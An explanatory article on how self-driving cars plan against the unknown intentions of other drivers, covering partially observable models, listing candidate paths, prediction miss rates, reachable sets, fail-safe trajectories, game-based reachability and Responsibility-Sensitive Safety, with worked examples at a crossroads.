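# Worst-case planning for self-driving cars that cannot see other drivers' intentions

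## Why a driver's intention is hidden from the planner

Worst-case planning is a way for a self-driving car to choose its movements when the intentions of nearby drivers are unknown. The car's software lists the few paths that each nearby car could take, works out how each of its own possible plans would turn out if the other cars took those paths, and picks the plan whose worst result is the least bad. The car can measure another car's position many times a second with only a small error, but these measurements may not show whether the other car will turn at the next corner.

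The *ego vehicle* is the self-driving car making the plan. An *agent* is any other road user near it, usually a car with a human driver. A *path* is the line an agent follows over the road, such as straight on or a right turn, regardless of timing. A *trajectory* is a path plus the time at which the agent reaches each point on it. An agent's *intention* is the path its driver means to take.

### From sensors to a plan

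*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical self-driving system as a chain of separate programs. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) gather data. One program matches the data to a stored map to locate the car. A perception program detects objects on the road and estimates their positions and speeds. From these estimates, a prediction program forecasts the objects' trajectories over the next several seconds. A planning program then chooses a safe and comfortable trajectory for the car, and a control program turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

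The prediction step should take drivers' intentions into account, but no earlier step supplies them, so it has to forecast from what agents have already done and the layout of the road. In *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model* (2025), for example, the planner's input is two seconds of past positions and headings for each nearby vehicle. The model also represents the drivers' intentions, which no sensor measures.

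Newer systems replace much of the chain with one neural network that runs from sensor data to driving commands, a design known as end-to-end. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to version 12 of Tesla's driving software, in 2024. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a design between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate layer on board checks those trajectories. Both designs still have to infer other drivers' intentions from sensor data, though a network that learns from millions of hours of driving may guess better than hand-written rules.

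Tas (2023) separates the visible part of an agent from the hidden part in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments*. The visible part is the agent's physical state (position, heading and speed), which sensors measure with some noise. The hidden part is the route the driver has in mind and the manoeuvre the driver means to make along it, such as yielding or driving on. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) make the same division in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, their survey of 200 models of driver behaviour, and add the driver's habits and mental picture of the surroundings to the hidden part. They call the thinking behind a driver's decisions "inherently unobservable".

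Both parts are uncertain, but in different ways. A noisy position estimate is a little off, and further measurements usually bring it closer to the truth. Uncertainty about intention is between distinct possibilities. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this kind with a robot in an office building that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Averaging the two puts it between floors. Averaging "straight on" and "right turn" likewise gives a path over the kerb that no driver would take. Tas ranks uncertainty about routes and manoeuvres as the most important kind for a planner, because a wrong guess can lead to a decision that causes a crash.

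Tas expects disputes to arise even if vehicles broadcast their intentions by radio. A driver can also change course after the broadcast.

### A junction with one unknown

In one example, the ego vehicle approaches a crossroads on the minor road, in a country where traffic drives on the right. It faces a yield sign and plans to drive straight across. It is 30 m from the area where the paths cross and travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h). It can brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s². Car B approaches from the left on the main road, 40 m from the junction, also at 10 m/s.

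Car B may go straight on and cross the ego vehicle's lane. It may instead turn right into the minor road, passing the ego vehicle in the opposite lane without entering the ego vehicle's lane. It is also physically possible for car B to turn left into the road the ego vehicle is heading for, but a sign forbids it.

The ego vehicle can measure or look up everything in this description except which of those paths Car B's driver has chosen.

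A turn signal is the obvious clue to a driver's intention. *DeepSignals* (2019), which uses a neural network to read signals from video, argues that a signal can give seconds of extra time to react, and that without one a parked car may look as likely to pull out as to stay put. Reading the signal is itself a small problem, because in the image a left-turn signal flashes on the left side of a car seen from behind but on the right side of an oncoming car.

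Drivers often turn without signaling, however. *Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* (2015) analyzed recordings of 108 drivers on their ordinary trips and found that they failed to signal 25 percent of their left turns and 29 percent of their right turns. They were about five times more likely to signal on larger surface roads than on local ones, and somewhat more likely with a vehicle in front of them. The paper concluded that a signal alone may be too unreliable to predict a car's path.

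At the crossroads, a missing signal is less dangerous for the ego vehicle than a false one. If Car B turns right without signalling, the ego vehicle loses a few seconds yielding to a car that never crosses its lane. The danger comes when Car B signals right but drives straight on. The 2015 study gives no rate for this because it looked only at turns. The British government thinks it common enough to warn drivers about. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a chapter of the Highway Code, tells them that another vehicle's indicator may still be on from earlier.

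Lane position is stronger evidence, since drivers in a right-turn lane are legally required to turn right and usually do, but it can still be misleading. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a crash on June 3, 2022. One of the company's driverless taxis was turning left while a car approached from the opposite direction at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the car would turn right, into the road the taxi was entering, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver then swung out of the lane, went straight and hit the taxi's right rear side.

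Police put most of the blame on the speeding driver, and Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. That count does not show how often the prediction was wrong, because it would leave out wrong predictions that did not end in a crash. Cruise also reported that its next software release would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. The case is awkward for any planner because the two possible paths called for opposite responses. Braking would have been right if the other car had turned, but it did not turn, and braking left the taxi in its way. Stopping is safe only if the car stops outside every path the other car might take.

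### Why looking again does not solve it

Tas explains that uncertainty grows the further ahead a planner looks and that computing power is limited, so the software plans only a short stretch of the future and then recalculates the whole plan with fresh measurements. Replanning seems to offer an easy solution, in which the car drives on, keeps watching Car B, and decides once Car B's driver has shown where it is going.

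A moving car needs distance to stop, though, and that sets a deadline. With speed $v$ and braking $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 12.5 \text{ m}.$$

The ego vehicle is 30 m from the crossing area, so it can travel 17.5 m before it has to brake. At a constant 10 m/s that takes 1.75 seconds. The time available is actually shorter, because this calculation ignores the delay between the decision to brake and the brakes taking effect.

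If the software replans ten times a second, it makes about seventeen new plans in those 1.75 seconds. They help only if Car B does something in that time that distinguishes one path from another. A driver who is going straight and a driver who will turn right may hold the same lane and speed throughout. After the deadline, no new plan can stop the ego vehicle short of the crossing area. The ego vehicle can postpone the deadline by slowing down early, but it then loses time even when Car B turns right and there was no need to wait.

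### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually write such a problem down as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The parts are simple taken one at a time.

A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. For the crossroads it could be

$$s = (x_E,\ v_E,\ x_B,\ v_B,\ g),$$

where $x$ and $v$ are the position and speed of the ego vehicle and of Car B, and $g$ is Car B's path: straight, right or left.

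An *action* is something the planner can do at each step. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, study a junction without traffic lights and allow four: hard braking, moderate braking, constant speed and acceleration. Their numbers fit the ego vehicle here exactly:

$$a \in \{-4,\ -2,\ 0,\ +2\}\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. The same action can lead to different states, because other drivers do not behave like clockwork. Bouton and colleagues, for instance, add a random change of up to 1 m/s² to the other car's acceleration at every step. The transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$:

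$$T(s,a,s') = \Pr(s' \mid s,a).$$

"Markov" refers to the assumption inside this formula, that only the present state and action matter and the earlier history does not.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, so that the planner has an answer ready however things develop:

$$a = \pi(s).$$

To compare policies the planner also needs a *reward* $R(s,a)$, a number that scores each step, with a bonus for getting across and a heavy penalty for a collision. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up the MDP. Solving it means finding, for each state, the action with the best expected total:

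$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the average value of the states that may follow. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

All of this presumes that the planner knows $s$, and at the crossroads it does not know $g$. Bouton and colleagues make the presumption openly: they treat the other car's route as perfectly observable and leave hidden intentions to later work. Without it the problem becomes a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, which Kaelbling and colleagues define as an MDP whose current state the decision-maker cannot observe. The decision-maker receives an *observation* $o$ instead, and the model gains a function for the probability of each observation, given the last action and the state it led to:

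$$O(s',a,o) = \Pr(o \mid s',a).$$

If Car B has not yet signalled, slowed or moved over, the state in which it will go straight and the state in which it will turn right produce the same observation. The best policy for the MDP may well be to brake in one state and keep going in the other, but the planner cannot follow that policy because it cannot tell which state it is in. It has to choose one action for both, based on its observations so far. Planners commonly summarize these observations as a *belief*, a probability for each possible path.

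The planner can make that choice in three ways. First, it can plan only for the most likely path. Kaelbling and colleagues call this plausible in some cases but not enough in general, because it ignores the planner's uncertainty. If a right turn is most likely, the ego vehicle drives past its last braking point as though Car B had already turned. Second, the planner can weigh every path by its probability and take the action that does best on average, so that a small chance of a collision counts against a large chance of saving a few seconds. Third, it can ignore the probabilities and choose the plan with the best worst-case outcome across the listed paths, which at this junction means being ready to stop for Car B until Car B can no longer go straight.

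## Listing the paths a nearby car could take

A worst-case planner prepares for the worst path on a list of those a nearby car could take. The list must be short enough to check many times a second and must include the path the driver actually takes. Software can build it from a lane map, from a fixed set of manoeuvres, or with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Many published methods combine these approaches.

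### Following the lane map

A lane map stores the centreline of each lane and links it to the lanes it leads into. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2020), from Uber's self-driving division, describes how to list a car's possible paths on such a map and gives the distances to use. The program finds the lanes within 2 m (about half a lane's width) of a detected car's centre. A car near the middle of its lane should match only that lane, while a car straddling a line matches two. The program then follows every link forward from each matching lane for 80 m, the distance a car covers in six seconds at 30 mph. Where a lane splits, the path splits too. Each path is a row of points 1 m apart, with no times attached.

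The length of the list depends on the road. In one scene, a car approaching a junction gets four paths, and a car in a right-turn-only lane gets two. On Uber's driving data, the list averaged 2.8 entries per car, including one for drivers who do not follow a lane. Other methods gave every car the same 64 or 2,206 trajectories, which slows down any planner that has to check them all.

Car B is in a single lane, 40 m from the junction, so the search finds one starting lane and reaches 40 m past the junction. At the junction, the lane links to the road straight ahead and to the minor road on the right. If the map records the sign that forbids the left turn, it has no link for that turn, and the list contains two paths. The list leaves out drivers who ignore the sign, which is a separate problem.

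A short search can miss paths that a car could soon take. In *Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Behavior Prediction in Urban Environments*, Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues (2018) search the map in much the same way but look only 30 m ahead in their tests. For Car B, that search would end 10 m short of the junction and return a single path, although Car B could be in the junction four seconds later.

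Some paths on the list are nearly identical. If Car B slowed to 5 m/s, it would cover 30 m in the next six seconds, and "straight on" and "right turn" would follow the same line for that distance. The planner can merge them until Car B gets closer. Duplicates also appear when a car straddles two lanes that lead to the same road. Schulz and colleagues match routes from one moment to the next by checking whether they involve the same choice at every junction, and the planner can use this check to merge duplicates.

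*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) adds a final step that removes paths the car cannot physically follow in the time available, such as a U-turn at high speed. Car B's right turn stays on the list because the car can slow to 4 m/s for the corner by braking at only about 1 m/s² over the 40 m.

*Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals* (2021) points out that this method handles lane changes badly because the driver leaves one centreline partway along and joins another. *Goal-Directed Occupancy Prediction for Lane-Following Actors* (2020) avoids this problem by dividing each path into short cells and predicting which cells the car will enter. A car that changes lane then enters the early cells of one path and the later cells of the neighbouring path.

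### Manoeuvres, and who goes first

The second method starts from a fixed list of manoeuvres. According to Schulz and colleagues, the list is usually keep lane, change left and change right for motorways, and left, straight and right for junctions. Brown and colleagues found models that add ways of driving along a lane, such as cruising or following the car in front. A fixed list is simple, but unlike a search of the map, it can be ambiguous, because "left" may describe two different roads at a five-way junction.

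A list of possible paths can also include the order in which cars go, which a path alone leaves out. Schulz and colleagues separate a driver's *route intention*, the sequence of lanes the driver means to follow, from the *manoeuvre intention*, the order in which the driver means to pass through conflict areas, where routes overlap. A different manoeuvre intention can change what happens completely, even if the path stays the same. In *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) accept that frequent replanning may make up for small errors in another car's predicted motion, but argue that it does not resolve who goes first.

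Suppose the yield sign at the crossroads faced Car B instead of the ego vehicle. At constant speed, the ego vehicle would reach the crossing area after 3 seconds and Car B after 4. If Car B goes straight and yields, the ego vehicle has no deadline for clearing the area. If Car B goes straight without yielding, the ego vehicle must either clear the area within 4 seconds or wait until Car B has passed. One forecast can't cover both cases, so the planner needs two entries for the straight path, "straight, yields" and "straight, does not yield". The right turn still needs only one entry because it has no conflict area with the ego vehicle's path.

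With the sign in its actual position, Schulz and colleagues would list Car B's straight path only once. They consider different passing orders only for drivers without right of way, because in their data drivers with priority typically ignored other cars approaching the junction. This leaves out the driver who has priority but stops to wave the ego vehicle through. At this junction, that omission delays the ego vehicle somewhat but does not make it less safe.

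Leaving out an order of passing can also make the software infer the wrong path for the other car. In one simulation, a car that should have yielded to cross traffic turned left ahead of it. A version of the program that assumed the car would yield inferred a right turn, because that was the only path without a conflict. A version that listed both orders inferred the left turn.

### Candidates from a trained network

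A learned predictor takes the map and the recent movements of all agents, and returns a fixed number of trajectories, usually six, each with a score. Nobody has to write these options down beforehand. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which one part of the network condenses the scene into a list of numbers, a second turns this into six separate summaries, and a third converts each summary into a trajectory and its score. Because the trajectories include timing, two of the six may follow the same path at different speeds, or with and without yielding.

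Training a model to predict several different paths is hard because each recording shows only the one the driver took. The usual method therefore corrects only the guess, out of six, that came closest to the real movement. The other five get little guidance and often end up as near-copies. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes a common fix, producing 64 candidates and deleting those that end too close to a better-scoring one until six remain. Zhou and colleagues instead condition each guess on the earlier ones, so that later guesses can cover paths the earlier ones missed.

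Networks can also overfit to the street layouts in their training data. Zhang and colleagues trained several predictors in one American city and tested them in another with more unusual roads. The average error of the single most likely forecast rose by about 1 percent for their map-based method and by 15 percent for a method that adjusts 64 standard trajectories.

The scores also need care, because they may determine which candidate paths reach a worst-case planner's list, even though the planner ignores probabilities once it has the list. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) tests its scores only as a ranking and leaves open whether they suit a planner.

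### How often the list misses

A plan that is safe for every entry is safe only if the driver does something on the list. Leaving aside errors in sensing and steering, the guarantee for one agent comes to

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \Pr(\text{the agent's movement is not on the list}).$$

A longer list makes the right-hand side smaller, but it also makes the planner more cautious, because an extra path can raise a plan's worst-case cost but never lower it. Listing everything a car might do would make the planner too cautious, so it is important to know how often a short list fails.

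Researchers measure this by comparing $k$ guesses with what the agent then did. Let $s^t$ be the agent's real position at time step $t$, and $\hat{s}_i^t$ its position in guess $i$. The *minimum final displacement error* is the distance between the real end point and the nearest guessed one, and the *minimum average displacement error* is the average distance along the whole of the best guess:

$$\text{minFDE}_k = \min_{i \le k} \lVert \hat{s}_i^T - s^T \rVert, \qquad \text{minADE}_k = \min_{i \le k} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}_i^t - s^t \rVert.$$

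The *miss rate* is the share of agents for which no predicted path ends close enough to the real end point. On Argoverse 2, an open collection of 250,000 traffic scenes from six cities, the limit is 2 m after six seconds. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules of another benchmark, sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and halves them for agents that start at less than 1.4 m/s.

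Xu and colleagues compare single networks (without combining several) on the Argoverse 2 test set, each with six guesses:

| Predictor | Year | Miss rate | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2023 | 16% | 0.65 m | 1.29 m |
| DeMo | 2024 | 13% | 0.61 m | 1.17 m |
| DONUT | 2025 | 14% | 0.63 m | 1.16 m |
| MoCAR | 2026 | 13% | 0.62 m | 1.17 m |

These figures have barely changed since 2024. The extra guesses do help, though. With only one guess, MoCAR's forecast ends an average of 4.08 m from the car's actual position.

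The 13 percent miss rate probably overstates how often drivers take a road that isn't on the list, because a forecast with the right path can still count as a miss if the speed is slightly off. If Car B goes straight at 10 m/s, it covers 60 m in six seconds. If it averages 10.4 m/s instead, it ends 2.4 m further on, which can be enough for a miss. But the rate is also an average that includes a lot of easy driving, and misses are more common in sharp turns, where a planner most needs the list to be complete. On the validation scenes, Xu and colleagues counted 3,007 cases in which the agent changed direction by at least 45 degrees. Their predictor missed 28 percent of these and 12 percent of the rest, and the two older predictors they tested missed 31 and 36 percent of the sharp turns.

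The choice of measure also affects which guesses a predictor offers. Knoche and colleagues drew two different sets of six guesses from one trained network on Waymo's benchmark. Choosing end points to cover as many outcomes as possible gave a miss rate of 9.0 percent, and the nearest guess ended an average of 1.33 m from the car's actual end point. Choosing them to minimize that distance reduced it to 1.03 m but raised the miss rate to 12.0 percent. Minimizing distance favors placing several guesses near the most likely outcome. A worst-case planner needs the first set, because extra guesses that a car will go straight don't help it prepare for a turn.

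Predictions are much worse when one guess has to fit several interacting agents at once. On Waymo's benchmark for that task, Zhou and colleagues report a miss rate of 38 percent for their entry, against 42 percent or more for the others they compare.

### Cars that leave the lanes

Some drivers don't follow any lane, so Zhang and colleagues add the extra entry mentioned above, which continues the car's current motion and ignores the map. In one of their scenes, this entry gets 27 percent of the probability for a car swinging out to pass another, compared with 2 percent for a car that keeps to its lane. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) also adds one path in the direction of travel, because the map may not capture what the driver intends.

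This helps with a car that is already drifting towards the kerb or into a car park. It does little for a stationary car whose driver has just selected reverse, because the car has no backward motion to continue yet and lane maps link lanes only in the legal direction. Waymo's rules sort real movements into straight, several kinds of turn, U-turns and stationary, with no category for reversing. Zhang and colleagues also leave parked cars out of their training data, so their good results do not show how the method would handle a parked car that pulls out.

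A driver who stops in the lane to park or drop off a passenger is a milder case, because the car stays on a listed path. But the planner's timing will be wrong if it assumed the car would be gone by a certain moment.

The software may fail to detect that a car's behaviour fits none of the listed paths. Schulz and colleagues simulated a car that waited a long time for cross traffic, and tracked it with a version of their program that ignored other vehicles. The car soon became slower than the program's model allowed for, even on the sharpest turn on the list. The program's estimate then switched at random between the routes, although none of them fit the car's behaviour. A planner could treat such a poor fit as a warning and keep clear of the whole area around the car.

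### Agents hidden from view

A planner cannot list the paths of a vehicle its sensors cannot see, because it has no starting position for that vehicle. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, therefore assume that a hidden vehicle is there. Their program finds each place where the edge of the visible area crosses a lane and puts a virtual vehicle there, with a range of possible positions, headings and speeds. The program then computes a *reachable set*, which is all the positions the vehicle could occupy at each later time within set limits, such as a top speed of 110 percent of the speed limit. A plan passes only if the self-driving car can stay clear of that set.

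Suppose a parked lorry hides the main road beyond 25 m to the left of the crossing area, including car B at 40 m. With a limit of 50 km/h, the virtual vehicle may be travelling at 55 km/h (15.3 m/s) and could cover the 25 m in 1.6 seconds. The ego vehicle needs 3 seconds to reach the crossing area, so it must slow down until it can see further, even if the road behind the lorry is empty.

The method checks for hidden vehicles only where lanes cross the edge of the car's view, and it assumes that vehicles don't reverse, so it misses a van backing out of a hidden driveway.

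### Dropping paths that never meet the ego vehicle's

Removing entries saves computing time, and it is often harmless. Car B's right turn never enters the ego vehicle's lane. Write $J(p, g)$ for the cost of plan $p$ when Car B takes path $g$. If the right turn is never worse for the ego vehicle than the straight path, whichever plan it chooses, then

$$\max\{J(p,\text{straight}),\ J(p,\text{right})\} = J(p,\text{straight}),$$

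and dropping the right turn leaves the choice of plan unchanged.

The condition must hold for every plan the ego vehicle might still use, including emergency ones. A swerve into the opposite lane of the minor road would put the ego vehicle where a right-turning Car B is heading, so a planner that might use this swerve must keep the right turn on its list. Indirect effects can also matter, such as when a car behind Car B pulls out to pass as Car B slows for the corner.

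Orzechowski and colleagues prune the edges of view in a similar way. They drop edges on lanes that neither cross nor lead into the ego vehicle's route, and keep only the foremost of several edges on the same side of a lane. Keeping an edge unnecessarily adds computing time but does not affect safety. But they also drop lanes without right of way, and the ego vehicle's own lane behind it, because they reason that the other driver would be to blame for a crash there. This relies on other drivers obeying the rules, and a driver who ignores a yield sign when leaving a hidden side street can still hit the ego vehicle.

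If the planner also tries to infer what Car B's driver intends, even a harmless path is worth keeping. If the right turn is deleted, going straight on is the only path left to explain why Car B begins to slow down. The planner can leave the right turn out of its collision checks and still keep it as a possible explanation for Car B's behavior.

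## How badly a driver may be assumed to behave

A path fixes where a car may go but not how fast it gets there. On the straight path, Car B reaches the junction in four seconds at its present speed, in 2.6 seconds if its driver accelerates at 4 m/s², and never if the driver stops. The worst case therefore depends on how hard the planner assumes the other driver may accelerate, brake and steer. Tight limits let the ego vehicle keep moving but don't protect it against a driver who exceeds them, while loose limits protect it against more drivers but leave few plans that count as safe.

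### Every position the other car could reach

Reachable sets, which the previous section used for vehicles hidden behind a parked lorry, work the same way for a car in plain view. The program starts from the car's measured position and speed, plus a margin for sensor error. If $X_0$ contains the states the car may be in now and $a_{\max}$ is the largest acceleration it can produce, the reachable set at time $t$ is

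$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\,x(t) \;:\; x(0)\in X_0,\ |a(\tau)| \le a_{\max}\ \text{for all } \tau \le t\,\}.$$

A plan still passes only if the self-driving car stays clear of every other agent's reachable set. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early form of this check in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

Suppose Car B can accelerate and brake at up to 4 m/s². After $t$ seconds it will have travelled at most $10t + 2t^2$ metres and at least $10t - 2t^2$ metres. The lower limit applies until the car stops, after 12.5 m. The last column of the table adds the 55 km/h speed cap from the lorry example.

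| Time | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Longest with speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 28 m | 27 m |
| 3 s | 12.5 m | 48 m | 42 m |
| 5 s | 12.5 m | 100 m | 73 m |

The set grows quickly because a difference in acceleration produces a difference in position that increases with the square of time. Even with the cap, the set reaches the crossing area after 2.85 seconds, just before the ego vehicle would get there at constant speed, so the plan to drive straight across fails. Planning to cross later doesn't help because Car B might have slowed down or stopped anywhere along the way, which keeps the crossing area in the set for the rest of the plan. A planner that looks far enough ahead may find every way forward blocked, a failure called freezing that is discussed in a later section.

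Traffic law can make the sets smaller. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, derives most of the limits from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted. The planner assumes that other cars do not reverse in a lane, leave the road or move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and that they exceed the speed limit by at most a fixed factor. It also assumes that they keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle when they follow it or merge in front of it, and do not endanger it while it overtakes them. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) goes further and allows each car only one lane change within the planning horizon.

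Forgetting to program a rule makes the predicted sets too large, which slows the car's progress but does not make it less safe. The risk comes from the programmed rules, because drivers may break them. Breşug (2021), in *Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles with Safety Guarantees*, compared predicted sets with recorded cars on US Highway 101, and the recorded movements stayed inside the sets. This is encouraging for motorways, but junctions have more rules that drivers could break.

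If a plan passes this check, the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this property *legal safety*.

### Keeping an emergency plan in reserve

Drivers need to plan about ten seconds ahead to drive smoothly, but over ten seconds the reachable sets cover most of the road. Pek therefore has the ego vehicle make two plans. The first is long and comfortable, and is based on what the other drivers will most likely do. The second is a *fail-safe trajectory* that branches off the first after a short stretch and leads to a state where the vehicle can remain safely, such as a standstill away from other traffic. The vehicle checks only that short stretch and the fail-safe trajectory against the reachable sets.

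At the crossroads, the long plan might assume that Car B will turn right and that the ego vehicle can drive straight across. The fail-safe trajectory would be a stop at the yield sign. The ego vehicle drives the first stretch and computes a new fail-safe trajectory before it reaches the branching point. If it cannot find a new one, it follows the old one, which is still safe because the earlier check covered everything Car B could legally do. The ego vehicle can therefore approach as though Car B will turn right until the last point where it can still stop.

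Pek tested this in more than a hundred drives with a BMW 7 Series on a closed test site, and also on recorded traffic in and around Munich, and concluded that the check did not make the car overly cautious. But recorded drivers cannot react to the car under test, so we can't tell from the recordings what the driver behind would have done if the car had braked to follow a fail-safe trajectory.

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachable sets to check a language model's decisions, which no one can verify by reading the code. The model receives a written description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of three actions, such as "decelerate, follow lane". For each action in turn, the program computes where the ego vehicle could go while carrying it out and staying clear of the other cars. If no such position remains at some point within the horizon, the program rejects the action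 and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o, one of the models used, took 5.56 seconds to answer.

They ran the system in a motorway simulator at three levels of difficulty, with 30 runs at each, and compared it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver. The table gives the range over the three levels.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance in completed runs | Time spent in emergency braking |
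|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 95–117 m | not applicable |
| Check against most likely movements | 73–83% | 94–114 m | 7% |
| Check against reachable sets | 100% | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| Check against reachable sets and traffic rules for the ego vehicle | 100% | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

Using reachable sets eliminated all the collisions and reduced the distance travelled only slightly in light traffic. Most of the lost distance came from also requiring the ego vehicle to follow traffic rules, including keeping a safe following distance. Many runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car in front, so it first had to brake hard to open a gap. The time horizon also affects the comparison, because the check looked 3 seconds ahead when it used the most likely movements and only 1.6 seconds ahead when it used reachable sets. The simulated drivers all followed a standard car-following model,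 so the absence of collisions is little evidence of safety around drivers who behave badly.

### A game against a driver who wants to crash

A weakness of reachable sets is that they ignore the ego vehicle's ability to respond when it sees the other car swerve. The program fixes the ego vehicle's plan, lets the other car do anything, and checks for an overlap. On a motorway, the reachable set of a car in the next lane may spread over the ego vehicle's lane within a second or two, although the ego vehicle could easily brake if that car came across.

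*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* takes these reactions into account by treating the encounter as a game. One player steers the ego vehicle and tries to keep the cars apart. The other steers the agent and tries to make them collide. Both can see the situation and change their actions at every moment. Let $x$ describe the two cars' relative position and heading and their speeds, and let $d(x)$ be the gap between them, negative if they overlap. The value of the game is the smallest gap that occurs when both sides play as well as possible:

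$$V(x) = \max_{\text{ego}}\ \min_{\text{agent}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ d(x(t)).$$

If $V(x)$ is positive, the ego vehicle can avoid this agent whatever the agent does. If $V(x)$ is zero or less, a sufficiently skilled and hostile driver can force a collision. The program works backwards from collisions to find all the states where this is possible, and the ego vehicle must stay out of them.

Only physics limits the other driver in this game. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues gave both cars the same power, steering and friction limits in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2019). If the hostile car were faster, it could eventually catch the ego vehicle from any distance, and no state would be safe.

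They describe the two cars with seven numbers, and solving the game on a grid of about ten million points took 70 hours. The ego vehicle does not have to repeat this on the road. It looks up the stored values a hundred times a second, and when $V$ falls below a small threshold, it restricts itself to steering and braking commands $u$ that keep the value from falling further, whatever the other driver's command $w$:

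$$\min_{w}\ \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w) \ge 0.$$

Here $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, so the left side is the rate at which $V$ changes if the other driver does the worst thing possible. Within this restriction, the ego vehicle stays as close as it can to its existing plan.

Leung and colleagues tested this on a full-size experimental car in a manoeuvre where two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance. The other car was simulated, and the person driving it with a joystick sometimes swerved carelessly into the experimental car's path. They compared their controller with one that only followed the plan and one that switched to the strongest evasive action whenever the value became too low. The plan-following controller did nothing to avoid the other car. The switching controller kept the value highest but braked hard and swerved far outside its lane.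 Their own controller was nearly as safe as the switching controller and nearly as smooth as the plan-following one. In a further test, the car tracked a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with its own laser sensors and moved gently aside when the small car came towards it.

The value nevertheless dipped below zero in their trials, which should be impossible if the theory holds. In one case it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, meaning that the cars would have overlapped by 30 cm if the other driver had then played perfectly. Leung and colleagues trace this to their model of the ego vehicle, which assumed that the car could change its steering angle instantly. Turning the wheels from one extreme to the other actually takes about two seconds. A larger safety threshold might have given the steering time to catch up, but the cars would then have counted as too close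 at the start, and the ego vehicle could not have swapped lanes even with a cooperative driver. A guarantee against a hostile driver thus also depends on an accurate model of the ego vehicle.

### What a reasonable driver must be ready for

Human drivers do not prepare for everything physically possible. They pass within a metre of oncoming cars and trust them to stay in their lane. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which expresses this kind of trust in formulas. They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and look for assumptions about other drivers that a court would probably find reasonable.

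The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The distance between them is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car's driver or software takes a time $\rho$ of 1 second to respond.

During the response time the rear car may still be accelerating, say at 2 m/s². It covers

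$$v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 = 20 + 1 = 21 \text{ m}$$

and ends up at 22 m/s. It then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² until it stops, which takes a further

$$\frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} = \frac{22^2}{8} = 60.5 \text{ m}.$$

Meanwhile, the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s² and moves forward

$$\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} = \frac{20^2}{16} = 25 \text{ m}$$

before it stops. The gap must make up the difference:

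$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\} = 21 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ m}.$$

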